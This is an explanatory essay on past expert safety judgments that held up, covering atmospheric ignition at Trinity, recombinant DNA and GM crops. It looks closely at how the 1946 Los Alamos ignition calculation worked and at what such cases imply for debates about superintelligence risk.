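# New technologies whose expert safety judgments held up, and what they imply for superintelligence

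## What does it mean for a safety judgment to have held up?

A safety judgment is a stated conclusion by relevant experts that a technology, used in a specified way, will not cause a specified harm. Engineers, doctors and regulators make these judgments all the time, and people mostly remember the ones that were wrong. In the three cases below, the alarm was serious, experts concluded that the danger was small or absent, and the harm has not appeared.

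The oldest case concerns the atomic bomb. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked a small group at Berkeley whether the heat of an atomic explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing energy that would set off more fusion until the whole atmosphere burned. His colleague Hans Bethe worked on the problem and found this outcome "incredibly unlikely", as he later told the science journalist John Horgan (*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*). The atmosphere did not ignite when the United States exploded the first bomb, in the Trinity test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945.

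Recombinant DNA is made by joining DNA from different organisms and copying the result in a host cell. In July 1974, a group of American scientists called for a voluntary halt to some experiments with it because they feared that harmless microbes could become human pathogens if they gained genes for antibiotic resistance, toxins or cancer. In February 1975, a conference at Asilomar, California, let the research go ahead under strict rules. Twenty years later, Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, knew of no documented hazard to public health.

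American farmers began growing genetically modified soybeans and maize in 1996, and critics feared that the plants would contain unexpected toxins or allergens. A committee of the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, later re-examined the original studies. Its report, *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), found no higher risk to health from genetically modified foods than from their conventional versions.

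The question now comes up about superintelligence, an AI system that would outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Companies are trying to build one, and some researchers warn that it could kill everyone. In 2025, the public Statement on Superintelligence called for a ban until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. People who find the warnings overblown can point to earlier alarms about harms that never happened, but how much those cases support their view depends on why the harms didn't happen.

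### Who judged, which harm, which use, what evidence

A safety judgment has four parts: who judged, which harm they ruled out, in which use of the technology, and on what evidence. The National Academies' finding has all four. A committee of experts judged that eating food from crops then on the market posed no greater risk to human health than eating the unmodified food. The committee based this on chemical comparisons, animal feeding tests, health data on livestock and human epidemiology.

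Changing any of the four would make it a different judgment. The committee did not call modified food absolutely safe, and it did not think anyone could say that of any food. It also did not vouch for future crops, warning that more complex changes might leave a plant without a conventional counterpart similar enough for comparison.

A safety judgment's scope is the harms, uses and scale it covers, and harms outside that scope neither confirm nor refute it. The judgment that the Trinity nuclear test would not ignite the atmosphere held up, even though fallout from the test reached people living nearby. Researchers at the National Cancer Institute have determined that the fallout contributed to excess thyroid cancers, according to the National Security Archive. A summary on JD Supra, a legal news site, gives the projection as perhaps several hundred extra cancers, past and future, with a range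 of 290 to 1,000. The range is wide partly because New Mexico only started tracking cancer cases thirty years after the test.

None of this makes the ignition judgment wrong, because Bethe had addressed whether nitrogen would burn, not fallout. But anyone who heard only that "the physicists say the test is safe" would have been badly misled.

The scope of a safety judgment has to come from what the experts said beforehand. Otherwise, a defender can excuse almost any failed assurance by saying afterwards that it never covered the harm that occurred. The reverse mistake is to call an alarm false because one feared harm didn't occur, even though the same source did another kind of damage. Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* examined 88 alleged false alarms about health and the environment and found several cases of this mistake. It classified nuclear power and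 the Three Mile Island reactor accident under "too narrow a definition of risk".

### A good outcome and good reasoning

A safety judgment held up if the specified harm did not appear and later evidence supported the reasoning behind it. Both conditions are necessary because harms can fail to appear for different reasons.

A safety judgment sometimes holds up by luck, even though the reasoning behind it is bad. NASA's Space Shuttle returned safely from all 24 of its flights before Challenger broke up in January 1986. On some of those flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets, and officials took each safe return as evidence that the next flight would be safe too. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission of inquiry, rejected this argument in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. On one flight the gas had eroded a ring to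 a depth of a third of its radius. Officials claimed a threefold safety margin because a test ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep. Feynman replied that the rings were not designed to erode at all, so any erosion was a sign that the engineers did not understand the joint.

In other cases, later evidence tests the argument itself. Bethe told Horgan that in 1942 the physicists thought an atomic bomb might easily ignite liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen and a far better fusion fuel than air. They later found it very difficult. Unlike the atmosphere's survival, this finding tests the physics behind the judgment that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, and it supports that judgment. In biology, some critics had feared that moving genes between species would breach a natural barrier and disturb evolution. Berg and Singer describe how that worry faded once research showed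 that such exchanges occur in nature.

Harm may also fail to appear because people took the warning seriously. Recombinant DNA is the obvious example. Scientists everywhere observed the moratorium of 1974, and the guidelines that followed Asilomar prohibited some lines of research and required strict containment for others, using physical barriers or deliberately weakened host organisms to keep an experiment from spreading. Suppose a year passes under these rules and nobody falls ill. One observer concludes that the danger was imaginary, another that the rules worked. Both expected a year without illness, so the result cannot settle their disagreement. It shows only that the research was safe under the rules that year, not that it would have been safe without them.

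The solution is to relax the precautions and see what happens, which is roughly what governments did. By 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated, good high schools taught them, and scientists had carried out millions without incident. Berg and Singer conclude that the people who had seen no risk at all were right. Both had helped to raise the original alarm, so their admission carries some weight. They still defend the early strictness because there were few data to go on in 1975. The evidence is weaker for the experiments that remained regulated, since regulators relaxed the rules as knowledge accumulated and presumably freed the least risky work first.

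The same applies to alarms. In 1976 the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu that never came back, and the programme caused some deaths. Hansen and Tickner count this as a genuine false alarm, but argue that even with hindsight the decision was not obviously wrong, because much of the science at the time indicated that the virus could return, and it could have killed millions.

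### What a safe outcome is worth as evidence

A gamble with a 10% chance of disaster ends well nine times in ten, so a good outcome does very little to distinguish it from something safe.

Suppose someone thinks a new technology is equally likely to be harmless or to carry a 10% risk of disaster with each use. After one safe use, the probability that it is dangerous falls from 50% to 0.45/0.95, or about 47%. That probability drops below 5% only after 28 safe uses in a row.

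The shuttle's record before Challenger was also consistent with risk estimates that differed by a factor of a thousand. Feynman found that people at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight anywhere from about 1 in 100, the figure he heard from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, the figure from management. If the engineers were right, a run of 24 safe flights would still happen about 79% of the time. If management was right, it would happen almost always. Feynman compared relying on past safe flights to Russian roulette, where a harmless first shot is little comfort before the next. The eroded seals on those flights were better evidence of the risk than the safe returns. A technology with a substantial failure rate will usually produce problems and near misses before a disaster, and an observer who counts only disasters ignores that evidence.

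If a million comparable experiments pass without an accident, then with 95% confidence the risk per experiment is below about 3 in a million. This is why the record of recombinant DNA research is much stronger evidence than one safe test. But the calculation assumes that the experiments are comparable and that somebody would notice an accident. Some harms are hard to notice because they have a long latency, the time between exposure to a hazard and visible harm. Researchers can say with some precision whether a food is likely to make a person ill tomorrow, but the National Academies concede that any answer about whether eating it for many years shortens life by a year or so will be much less definitive. This is true of ordinary food as well as modified food. A long run of uneventful meals is therefore strong evidence against acute poisoning but much weaker evidence against a small, slow effect.

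The judgment that a nuclear bomb would not ignite the atmosphere has a worse problem, usually called survivor bias. If the judgment had been wrong, nobody would have lived to record the failure. Imagine a hundred planets that each test a bomb with a 10% chance of igniting the atmosphere. On about ninety of them, historians write that the physicists were right, and on the rest nobody survives to write anything. The surviving historians would have written the same thing if the risk had been zero, so they can't infer from their survival alone whether the risk was 10% or zero.

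Philosophers disagree over whether survivors may treat their own survival as evidence at all. But it seems clear that survivors will never find a past technology that killed everyone, whatever the true risks were, so the absence of such cases is no reason for comfort. Confidence that a nuclear explosion won't ignite the atmosphere therefore has to rest on the physics, with some allowance for a mistake in the calculation. The safety records of recombinant DNA and modified food are much better evidence, because a laboratory epidemic or a poisonous crop would have left plenty of witnesses.

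### Cases picked by their endings

These three cases are grouped together because they ended well, which limits what anyone can learn from them. If experts had made a hundred safety judgments and forty had failed, a writer could still describe three of the sixty successes accurately, and the reader would learn nothing about the forty failures. The cases can suggest explanations, such as that experts do well when they know the mechanism by which the harm would have to occur. But they cannot give a success rate, and they cannot confirm that explanation until someone checks whether experts lacked such knowledge when their judgments failed.

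To calculate how often safety judgments hold up, we would need a list of judgments drawn up before anyone knew the outcomes. Hansen and Tickner's study counts false alarms instead, so it can't give us that rate. They accepted a case as a false alarm only if a government had regulated the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the risk was absent. Four of the 88 candidates met both conditions: swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation and the maize disease Southern leaf corn blight. About a third turned out to be real risks. In another third, the science was still uncertain or disputed, and people had mistaken a lack of evidence of harm for evidence of safety.

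Four out of 88 does not measure how often reassuring experts are right. A few publications, several of them polemics against over-regulation, supplied most of the candidates. The study's definition of a false alarm also excludes every correct assurance that no regulator overrode. For example, experts were right that the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine does not cause autism, but the study does not count the supposed link as a false alarm because no government acted on it.

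The count is also contested. Hansen and colleagues first published it in 2007. The same year, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox objected in *Regulatory False Positives* that they had labelled many highly uncertain risks as "real" without any demonstrated harm, for example by treating regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as true values. If he is right, four is probably too low, but it is hard to say by how much. Many of the cases he has in mind would move only from "real" to "uncertain", because a risk that nobody has demonstrated may still exist.

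Genetically modified organisms are also among the 88, under the heading "the jury is still out", which makes it harder to claim that the judgment on modified food held up. The two assessments differ partly because the entry covers modified organisms in general, while the National Academies' judgment on this question was about the health of people who eat certain crops. They also differ partly because the Academies reported nine years after the count first appeared. The remaining disagreement is about how much evidence of "no difference found" is enough to call something "safe", and nobody has settled that for small effects that build up over decades.

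## How did physicists work out that an atomic bomb would not ignite the air?

Physicists had two main reasons for thinking the air would not burn. Hot air would radiate energy away faster than nuclear fusion could supply it, at any temperature. No bomb they expected to build could heat enough air to a temperature where fusion would even come close to matching that loss. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller worked out both reasons in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a classified Los Alamos report dated August 1946, a year after the Trinity test and four years after the argument started.

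### Teller's question and Bethe's first answer

A fission bomb splits heavy nuclei such as uranium. In the summer of 1942, Teller wanted to use the heat of such a bomb to fuse deuterium nuclei, which would release far more energy. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in a comment reproduced in Horgan (2023), *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, notes that the worry about igniting the air came up after Teller had presented this idea to the Berkeley group. If a fission bomb could set off fusion in deuterium, it might also do so in the surrounding air. Bethe told Horgan that the reaction Teller had in mind would turn two nitrogen nuclei into oxygen and carbon.

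J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon run Los Alamos, was alarmed enough to consult his superior, Arthur Compton. Sandia's *Early Thermonuclear Weapon Development* (1969) dates the visit to July 1942, at Compton's summer retreat in Michigan, but says Oppenheimer went because of news that deuterium might make a more powerful bomb than uranium. Both subjects came out of the same discussions, so he may well have raised both. Compton was a good person to ask about the air. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes him as the leading expert on the scattering of light and the cooling of very hot air. By Compton's later account, the two men concluded that they needed more experiments to rule out a runaway reaction.

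Bethe was much less worried. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* quotes a 1982 interview in which he said, "I didn't believe it from the first minute," and added that he would not have bothered with the trip. He had found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation. He asked whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react at all. Each carries seven positive charges, so at a given distance they repel each other 49 times as strongly as two hydrogen nuclei do. By Bethe's account, Teller soon agreed, and so did Oppenheimer once he was back. Wellerstein suspects that by 1991 Bethe was sick of the subject and played down how much effort and concern remained in 1945.

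Bethe's first answer had a gap, because nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Teller later put Konopinski on the problem at Los Alamos, and Bethe thought the result much better than his own estimate. The 1946 report gives that argument in detail, but it is dated after Trinity, so we can't tell from it whether every number was available before the test. Wiescher and Langanke say the report stayed secret until 1979, but a letter from Batzel, the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, lists it as declassified in February 1973 (*LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*, 1975).

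### How much energy fusion could supply

A fire spreads when each burning part heats the material next to it enough to burn. For nuclear burning to spread through the air, each newly heated region would have to produce more energy than it lost. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller therefore looked for an ignition temperature, at which energy production would catch up with energy loss. If there were no such temperature, the burning would die out however large the explosion that started it.

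Nitrogen was the obvious fuel because it makes up 78% of the air. Its common form, nitrogen-14, has seven protons and seven neutrons, and they are less tightly bound than the particles in oxygen-16. Wiescher and Langanke explain that two such nuclei would mostly exchange protons and neutrons and fly apart as a heavy fragment and a light one. The outcome that worried the three physicists most was a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle, which is a helium nucleus:

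¹⁴N + ¹⁴N → ²⁴Mg + ⁴He + 17.7 MeV

An MeV is a million electronvolts. Chemical burning releases a few electronvolts per molecule, so one of these fusions releases millions of times as much.

Two nitrogen nuclei can also merge completely into silicon, releasing about 27 MeV. The three physicists set this reaction aside because it is rare and because its energy comes out as a gamma ray, which would not keep the surrounding air hot. They then assumed that every fusion released the full 17.7 MeV, even though many would release less. For example, the reaction in Teller's original question, which produces oxygen and carbon, releases only about 10.5 MeV, calculated from modern nuclear masses.

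They also needed to know how often nuclei would react when they met. Physicists express this as a cross section, the size of the target that one nucleus presents to another, measured in barns. One barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres, roughly the cross-sectional area of a uranium nucleus. With no measurements for nitrogen, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller assumed that two nuclei would react every time they touched, which gave a cross section of about 2 barns. In reality, nuclei can touch and bounce apart without reacting. Wiescher, in *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*, calls the estimate crude but most likely a reliable upper limit.

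Before nuclei can touch, they must overcome their electrical repulsion, which physicists call the Coulomb barrier. Batzel puts this barrier at about 8.6 MeV for two nitrogen nuclei. That figure is consistent with the cross section, because two nitrogen nuclei that touch when their centres are 8.2 femtometres (8.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres) apart would have a barrier of 8.6 MeV and a target area of 2.1 barns.

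Nuclei with less energy than this occasionally get through the barrier by quantum tunnelling. George Gamow had worked out the odds in 1928, and he and Teller had used the same method in 1938 to calculate how fast nuclei fuse in stars. The odds fall steeply as the energy drops. By the standard formula, two nitrogen nuclei that meet with half the barrier energy get through about once in 75,000 tries, and at 1 MeV about once in 10³².

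The three physicists did the calculation twice. One version included Gamow's tunnelling factor. The other ignored the barrier and assumed a reaction cross-section of 2 barns at every energy. This greatly exaggerated the reaction rate, since it implied that nitrogen would fuse at room temperature. Energy losses exceeded gains in both versions, so the conclusion did not depend on the theory of tunnelling.

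The barrier matters less at higher temperatures. Physicists often give very high temperatures as energies, with 1 MeV equal to about 11.6 billion kelvin. According to tunnelling theory, the barrier cuts the fusion rate at 1 MeV to roughly a two-hundredth of what it would be otherwise. At 10 MeV, or 116 billion kelvin, most collisions are energetic enough to clear the barrier, and it reduces the rate by only about a fifth. The estimated fusion rate in the hottest air therefore depended almost entirely on the guess of 2 barns.

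The energy production per nucleus is

½ × N × σ × v × 17.7 MeV

where N is the number of nitrogen nuclei per cubic centimetre, σ is the cross section and v is the average speed at which nuclei approach each other. The half is there because each fusion uses up two nuclei. Air at sea level has about 4 × 10¹⁹ nitrogen nuclei per cubic centimetre, and at 10 MeV they approach each other at about 19,000 kilometres per second. With a cross section of 2 barns, each nucleus would react about once every 7 microseconds. That adds about 1.3 MeV per nucleus per microsecond.

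### Could something else in the air do better?

Hydrogen needed a separate check. Air contains little of it, but Konopinski, Marvin and Teller realised that a bomb over the ocean could throw up huge clouds of steam, which contains hydrogen. A hydrogen nucleus is a single proton with one positive charge, so it can approach a nitrogen nucleus much more easily than another nitrogen nucleus can.

Reactions between protons and nitrogen yield little usable energy. A proton that fuses with nitrogen-14 releases about 7.3 MeV, mostly as gamma rays. A proton can also react with nitrogen-15 to produce an alpha particle, but this releases only about 5 MeV, and just one nitrogen nucleus in 270 is nitrogen-15. The three physicists expected the cross-section for a proton and a nitrogen nucleus to be about 1 barn, half of what they had already assumed for two nitrogen nuclei. Adding hydrogen would therefore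 not make the air more dangerous than they had assumed.

The three physicists also considered whether an alpha particle, proton or neutron released by one fusion could trigger another reaction before it slowed down. Such particles move much faster than their surroundings, whereas the calculation above assumes that nuclei have the usual spread of speeds for a gas at a given temperature. The measured peak cross sections for neutrons and alpha particles striking nitrogen were only about an eighth of a barn, a sixteenth of the value assumed for nitrogen on nitrogen, and the physicists expected protons to behave much like neutrons. These extra reactions could add a little energy, but not enough to change the answer.

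### How hot air loses energy

At these temperatures, the air is a mixture of bare nuclei and free electrons. A fast particle from a fusion reaction transfers its energy most efficiently to particles of similar mass, so the other nuclei heat up first. A nitrogen nucleus is about 25,000 times as heavy as an electron, so energy passes between them more slowly, and the electrons stay much cooler than the nuclei.

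Electrons give off X-rays when they swerve past a nucleus. Physicists call this bremsstrahlung, German for "braking radiation". Its strength grows with the square of the nucleus's charge, so an electron passing nitrogen radiates about 49 times as much as one passing hydrogen. Nitrogen's high charge therefore helps prevent ignition both by making fusion harder and by speeding up cooling.

Fusion reactor designers face the same problem. *Applications of Nuclear Physics* (2017) identifies bremsstrahlung as the main radiation loss from a fusion fuel and the dominant consideration in how hot, dense and large the fuel must be to ignite. They use forms of hydrogen, which fuse far more easily than nitrogen and radiate far less.

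To calculate the energy loss, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller chose a temperature for the nuclei and found the electron temperature at which electrons would radiate energy as fast as they received it. They assumed that the X-rays the electrons emitted would escape the hot region, because air is transparent to them.

Air at the temperatures in the ignition calculation would emit hard X-rays, with energies of hundreds of thousands of electronvolts. These typically travel on the order of a hundred metres through ordinary air before they scatter, so they spread their energy over far more air than they came from. Most of the first radiation from a real bomb consists of much softer, or lower-energy, X-rays, which the nearby air absorbs, according to the Trinity Atomic Web Site. This absorption creates the fireball, and Wiescher and Langanke note that Trinity's fireball was opaque and held its heat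 in.

Even if the radiation stayed trapped, it would be as hot as the air, and the energy of radiation in a given space grows with the fourth power of its temperature. Batzel considers an extreme case in which all the nitrogen in the air burns and no radiation escapes. The temperature settles below 1.5 thousand electronvolts, or about 17 million kelvin, with more than 99% of the energy in the radiation. The standard radiation formula gives nearly the same temperature, about 1.4 thousand electronvolts. Nitrogen nuclei that hot almost never get through the barrier, so even trapped radiation takes away the heat that fusion needs.

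Physicists knew the energy losses much better than the energy gains. Wiescher says that wartime experiments at the University of Notre Dame on how electrons and radiation carry energy confirmed Compton's estimates of the loss. There was no comparable evidence for nitrogen fusion, so the three physicists made their largest exaggerations in the gains.

### The safety factor and the number 1.6

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller summarised the comparison with a safety factor, the rate of energy loss divided by the rate of energy production. The reaction dies out if this factor is above 1 and heats the air further if it is below 1.

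The safety factor is very large at moderate temperatures, because hardly any nuclei get through the barrier while the electrons already radiate strongly. As the air gets hotter, fusion speeds up far more than radiation does, partly because hot electrons pick up energy from nuclei less readily, so the nuclei can become very hot while the electrons stay cooler. Fusion levels off once most collisions clear the barrier. The safety factor is lowest, about 1.6, just above 10 MeV.

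In the worked example above, each nucleus gained about 1.3 MeV per microsecond. A safety factor of 1.6 means it would lose about 2.1 MeV in the same time, a net loss of 0.8 MeV, so the air would cool. Since the factor stays above 1 at every temperature, the air has no ignition temperature.

The three physicists called the fall in the safety factor disquieting, and 1.6 sounds small when the whole atmosphere is at stake. But the figure does not mean that Trinity came close to igniting the air. It applies at 116 billion kelvin, more than seven thousand times the temperature at the centre of the Sun. Wiescher and Langanke say that bombs heat the air only to a few million degrees, where nitrogen fusion practically stops and the safety factor is enormous.

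### How large a bomb would it take?

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller next asked what it would take to heat a large enough volume of air to 10 MeV. A tiny hot spot would not be enough, because the fast particles from fusion would escape and deposit their energy in the cold air outside. They estimated that an alpha particle could travel about 57 metres through air this hot before giving up its energy, so they took a sphere of that radius as the minimum volume.

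The energy required follows from a short calculation:

1. A sphere with a radius of 57 metres has a volume of about 780,000 cubic metres. At normal density, it contains about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei and 3 × 10³² electrons.
2. At a temperature of 10 MeV, a nucleus has an average energy of 15 MeV, so the nuclei need about 6 × 10³² MeV in total. The electrons are cooler but more numerous, and they raise the total to somewhere around 8 × 10³² MeV.
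3. Fissioning a kilogram of uranium or plutonium releases about 5 × 10²⁶ MeV. The nuclei alone would therefore need 1.2 million kilograms, and the whole sphere about 1.5 million kilograms or slightly more.

The Trinity bomb released as much energy as about 20,000 tons of TNT, or roughly what 1 kilogram of plutonium releases when it fissions. Even if all of that energy had gone into heating this sphere evenly, it would have fallen short by a factor of about 1.5 million.

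In practice, most of a fission bomb's energy is released as radiation, and the three physicists assumed that at most about 1% of the energy would heat the nuclei in the air. That raises the requirement to 150,000 tonnes of fissioned material, a solid block of nearly 8,000 cubic metres. This volume is consistent with the report's abstract, quoted in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, which refers to bombs with a volume "greater than 1,000 cubic meters".

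A hydrogen bomb would be more of a concern because deuterium nuclei have only one charge each. Burning deuterium therefore radiates weakly, and more of its energy stays in fast particles, which can heat the air directly. The 1% limit might then be far too optimistic. Even without that limit, the sphere would need an explosion of about 30,000 megatons, about 600 times the largest ever, the 50-megaton Soviet test of 1961.

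These numbers depend heavily on the radius, because the volume grows with its cube. If nitrogen fusion produced only oxygen and carbon, the fragments would carry more charge than alpha particles and stop sooner. A sphere with a radius of about 7 metres might then be enough. By the same arithmetic, that would take less than 3,000 kilograms of fissioned material at full efficiency, or about 55 megatons. This is still thousands of times Trinity's yield, but it is close to that of the largest bomb ever exploded. The size of the bomb required was therefore a very strong argument that Trinity was safe, but a weaker one for the weapons that Teller hoped to build next.

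The argument still holds in that case because of the energy balance. Producing oxygen and carbon releases less energy than producing magnesium and an alpha particle, which raises the lowest safety factor from 1.6 to about 2.7. A small hot sphere would also blow itself apart. At a temperature of 10 MeV, a typical nitrogen nucleus moves at about 14,000 kilometres per second and crosses 7 metres in half a microsecond. In that time, fusion would add only about 0.4 MeV to a nucleus that started with 15 MeV. Even in the 57-metre sphere, fusion would add only about 5 MeV before the nuclei had travelled one radius.

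### Why a larger fireball would not help

A big enough bomb could heat a very large sphere of air, from which few particles would escape, but a sphere that large loses energy in another way.

Compton had shown in the 1920s that an X-ray can bounce off an electron and lose some of its energy to it. In very hot air, the electrons' kinetic energy is greater than the energy of most of the X-rays, so an X-ray usually gains energy from the collision instead. Physicists call this inverse Compton scattering. Every such collision cools the electrons, which then take more heat from the nuclei.

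In a small sphere, this hardly matters because the X-rays leave without hitting anything. In air at normal density, a low-energy X-ray travels about 40 metres on average between collisions with free electrons, and a high-energy one travels farther. The effect therefore becomes important at about the size the sphere needs to retain its alpha particles. Making the sphere larger retains more of these particles but also lets the X-rays take more energy from the electrons.

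A fire that had somehow started would also go out. As the burning region grew, X-rays would collide more often on their way out, and the extra energy loss would quench the reaction after it had spread a short distance compared with the depth of the atmosphere. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller left this loss out of the figure of 1.6 and treated it as a further margin. That margin is why the abstract could call a chain reaction in air impossible even with bombs of thousands of tonnes.

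### How much did the exaggerations matter?

The three physicists wrote near the start that they would exaggerate the danger wherever their knowledge was at all questionable. They did this for the energy per fusion, the cross section and the barrier. They also assumed that fusion products left all their energy where they were produced, and that this energy went first to the nuclei and only later to the electrons that would radiate it away. Both assumptions made the air stay hot for longer in the calculation than it would in reality.

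Some of these choices matter more than others at the temperature where the margin is thinnest. Ignoring the barrier, for example, looks like the most extreme assumption, but it makes little difference near 10 MeV because most nuclei clear the barrier there anyway. The safety factor is much more sensitive to the cross section and to the energy per fusion. The losses at a given temperature don't depend on either, so the effect of changing them is simple proportion:

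| Assumption near 10 MeV | Safety factor |
|---|---|
| 2 barns, 17.7 MeV per fusion (as in the report) | 1.6 |
| 2 barns, 10.5 MeV per fusion | 2.7 |
| 1 barn, 17.7 MeV per fusion | 3.2 |
| 1 barn, 10.5 MeV per fusion | 5.4 |
| 3.2 barns, 17.7 MeV per fusion | 1.0 |

The last row shows the case that would have undermined the energy argument, ignoring inverse Compton scattering. Nitrogen nuclei would have had to react as if they were 60% larger in area, with every reaction taking the magnesium route. That was very unlikely, but in 1946 it was a judgment about something nobody had measured. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller said a better measurement of the cross section was desirable, and later experiments found a lower value than they had assumed.

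Exaggerated assumptions only protect against errors in the processes that someone has included. A generous cross section for nitrogen doesn't account for a reaction that nobody thought of, and in 1954 American weapon designers missed an important one in the lithium fuel of the Castle Bravo bomb. The ignition argument is less vulnerable to this kind of mistake because much of it concerns cooling. A forgotten reaction would still have had to produce energy faster than radiation removed it, using only the nuclei in air and water. The three physicists had checked the likely reactions, but they didn't claim to have excluded every possible way of burning, and they ended by asking for more work.

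## How sure could anyone be before the first test?

Bethe said he had been completely certain. When Horgan asked whether the fate of the world had crossed his mind as he watched the Trinity test, he said no. He worried only about the initiator, which he had helped design. It released the neutrons that start the chain reaction, and if it failed, the test would fizzle.

He told this story 46 years later. The physicists were also confident in the 1940s, but some put it more cautiously, and nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

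### What the physicists had in July 1945

The detailed report by Konopinski, Marvin and Teller came a year after the test. Konopinski and Teller had apparently written an earlier one in 1943, but they never published it, and historians know it only from references in other documents. Bethe remembered "one or two very good papers" by Konopinski, which is consistent with an earlier report. So somebody had probably done the detailed work before Trinity, though we can't tell how closely it matched the later version.

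The best evidence of doubt is a letter Teller wrote to Enrico Fermi on 31 October 1945. Teller said there was not "the remotest possibility" that a hydrogen bomb would ignite the atmosphere. He added that the risks had been greater at the first atomic test, because the conclusions then rested on "longer extrapolations from known facts". Teller wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, so he had a reason to make the past look riskier than the future. What had changed in the three and a half months since the test is also unclear. Nobody had yet measured the fusion of nitrogen, so he presumably meant that physicists had now seen how a real bomb behaves.

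Wiescher and Langanke say that without such measurements nobody could call ignition impossible. Bethe disagreed, and physics partly supports him. At ten million degrees, the standard formula for tunnelling cuts the fusion rate of nitrogen by more than a hundred powers of ten. Even a hundredfold error in the assumed size of the nucleus would have made no difference at that temperature. To be certain, Bethe had to assume only that the bomb would not heat the air vastly more than expected, that the theory of tunnelling was sound, and that nobody had overlooked a quite different reaction. These assumptions are reasonable, but measuring nitrogen fusion would not have settled all of them.

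People who had not done the calculations were less calm. James Conant, a chemist who helped run the wartime research programme, found the flash at Trinity much longer and brighter than he expected. For a moment he thought the atmosphere had caught fire, a possibility others had joked about minutes earlier. Fermi had been offering bets on it, but Bethe told Horgan that Fermi never believed it would happen and only wanted to relieve the tension.

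In the abstract of the 1946 report, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller call a chain reaction in air impossible, but in the conclusion they say only that it is "unreasonable to expect" one. They allow that the air might burn in some less simple way, and they end by saying that the complexity of the argument and the lack of satisfactory experiments make further work "highly desirable". They also warn that a reaction could die out within a few hundred metres and still cause a catastrophic shock and worldwide radioactive contamination, a danger missed by asking only whether the whole atmosphere would burn.

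Bethe's public statements also became firmer with time. Time reported that after the war he told the Senate's Atomic Energy Committee it "seems extremely unlikely" that atomic bombs could ignite the air or the sea. By the 1970s he was saying "impossible". Scientists often say "extremely unlikely" about things they don't believe at all, so the change may be only in tone. But several important checks also took place in between.

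### Where "three in a million" came from

Many accounts of Trinity claim that the physicists calculated a three-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The number comes from a March 1959 article in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Arthur Compton.

Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces a paragraph that gives Compton's limit as three in a million. He would stop the project if the chance of vaporising the earth was higher than that, and the calculation came out "slightly less". People also quote this limit as if it were the result. Horgan gives the calculated odds as slightly less than one in three million, but three in a million is about one in 333,000, which is nine times as likely.

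Buck's version is odd even when quoted correctly, because a calculation of something this uncertain would be very unlikely to land just under a limit chosen in advance. The limit is also less cautious than it sounds. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths.

Nobody has produced a calculation behind the figure. The 1946 report contains no probability of ignition. To turn its comparison of energy gains and losses into a probability, someone would have had to estimate how likely each possible value of the nitrogen cross section was, and there is no sign that anyone did. Bethe's response, quoted by Nautilus, was that "ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

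Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. He also told Horgan that Compton had never seen his calculations or Konopinski's much better ones, and so was still thinking about the danger years later. Buck's interview with Compton is also in some doubt because, according to Nautilus, many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word.

Compton may well have said something like it, since he and Oppenheimer had taken the question seriously in 1942. But the number comes from a journalist's account, fourteen years after the test, of a conversation with Compton, who had not seen the main calculations. It should not be used as an estimate of the risk at Trinity. It is still famous enough that the physicist Max Tegmark named a proposed measure of AI risk the "Compton constant".

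### What later checks added

The first challenge after the war concerned the United States' plan to explode an atomic bomb underwater at Bikini Atoll in the summer of 1946. In March, Percy Bridgman, who won the Nobel Prize in Physics that year, wrote to Bethe that the explosion might start fusion in the sea. Bridgman's field was high pressure, and he admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but he argued that even "the best human intellect has not imagination enough" to foresee what happens far into new territory. He thought the case for running even a slight risk of such a catastrophe would look very weak to an outsider. He also feared that the public might turn against science altogether if it later learned that the safety argument had been flimsy.

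The director of Los Alamos forwarded the letter to General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project, but it is not clear that the letter changed anything. That same month, Bethe published an article on whether air or water could explode. The underwater test took place on 25 July, nearly three weeks before the date on the Konopinski, Marvin and Teller report. The letter may have prompted that report, but nobody has shown that it did.

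In 1951, before the first test of a full hydrogen bomb, Teller asked the physicist Gregory Breit and his group to work through the problem again from first principles. According to Wellerstein's comment in Horgan, they found some better ways to treat it but reached essentially the same conclusion. A second team is less likely to repeat an arithmetic mistake, but it offers less protection against a mistake in the nuclear theory that both teams used.

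In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee built an accelerator to make the missing measurement of how often nitrogen nuclei fuse with each other, and to measure how often they fuse with oxygen and other nuclei. Alexander Zucker, a young physicist on the project, recalled that for security reasons nobody told them directly why the data mattered. Wiescher and Langanke report that nitrogen fused less readily than Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had assumed, so their guess had been on the safe side.

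The Oak Ridge measurement is better evidence than the survival of the atmosphere, because the team would have lived to report it if nitrogen had fused more readily than the physicists assumed. The result could have contradicted the 1946 argument, but it supported it.

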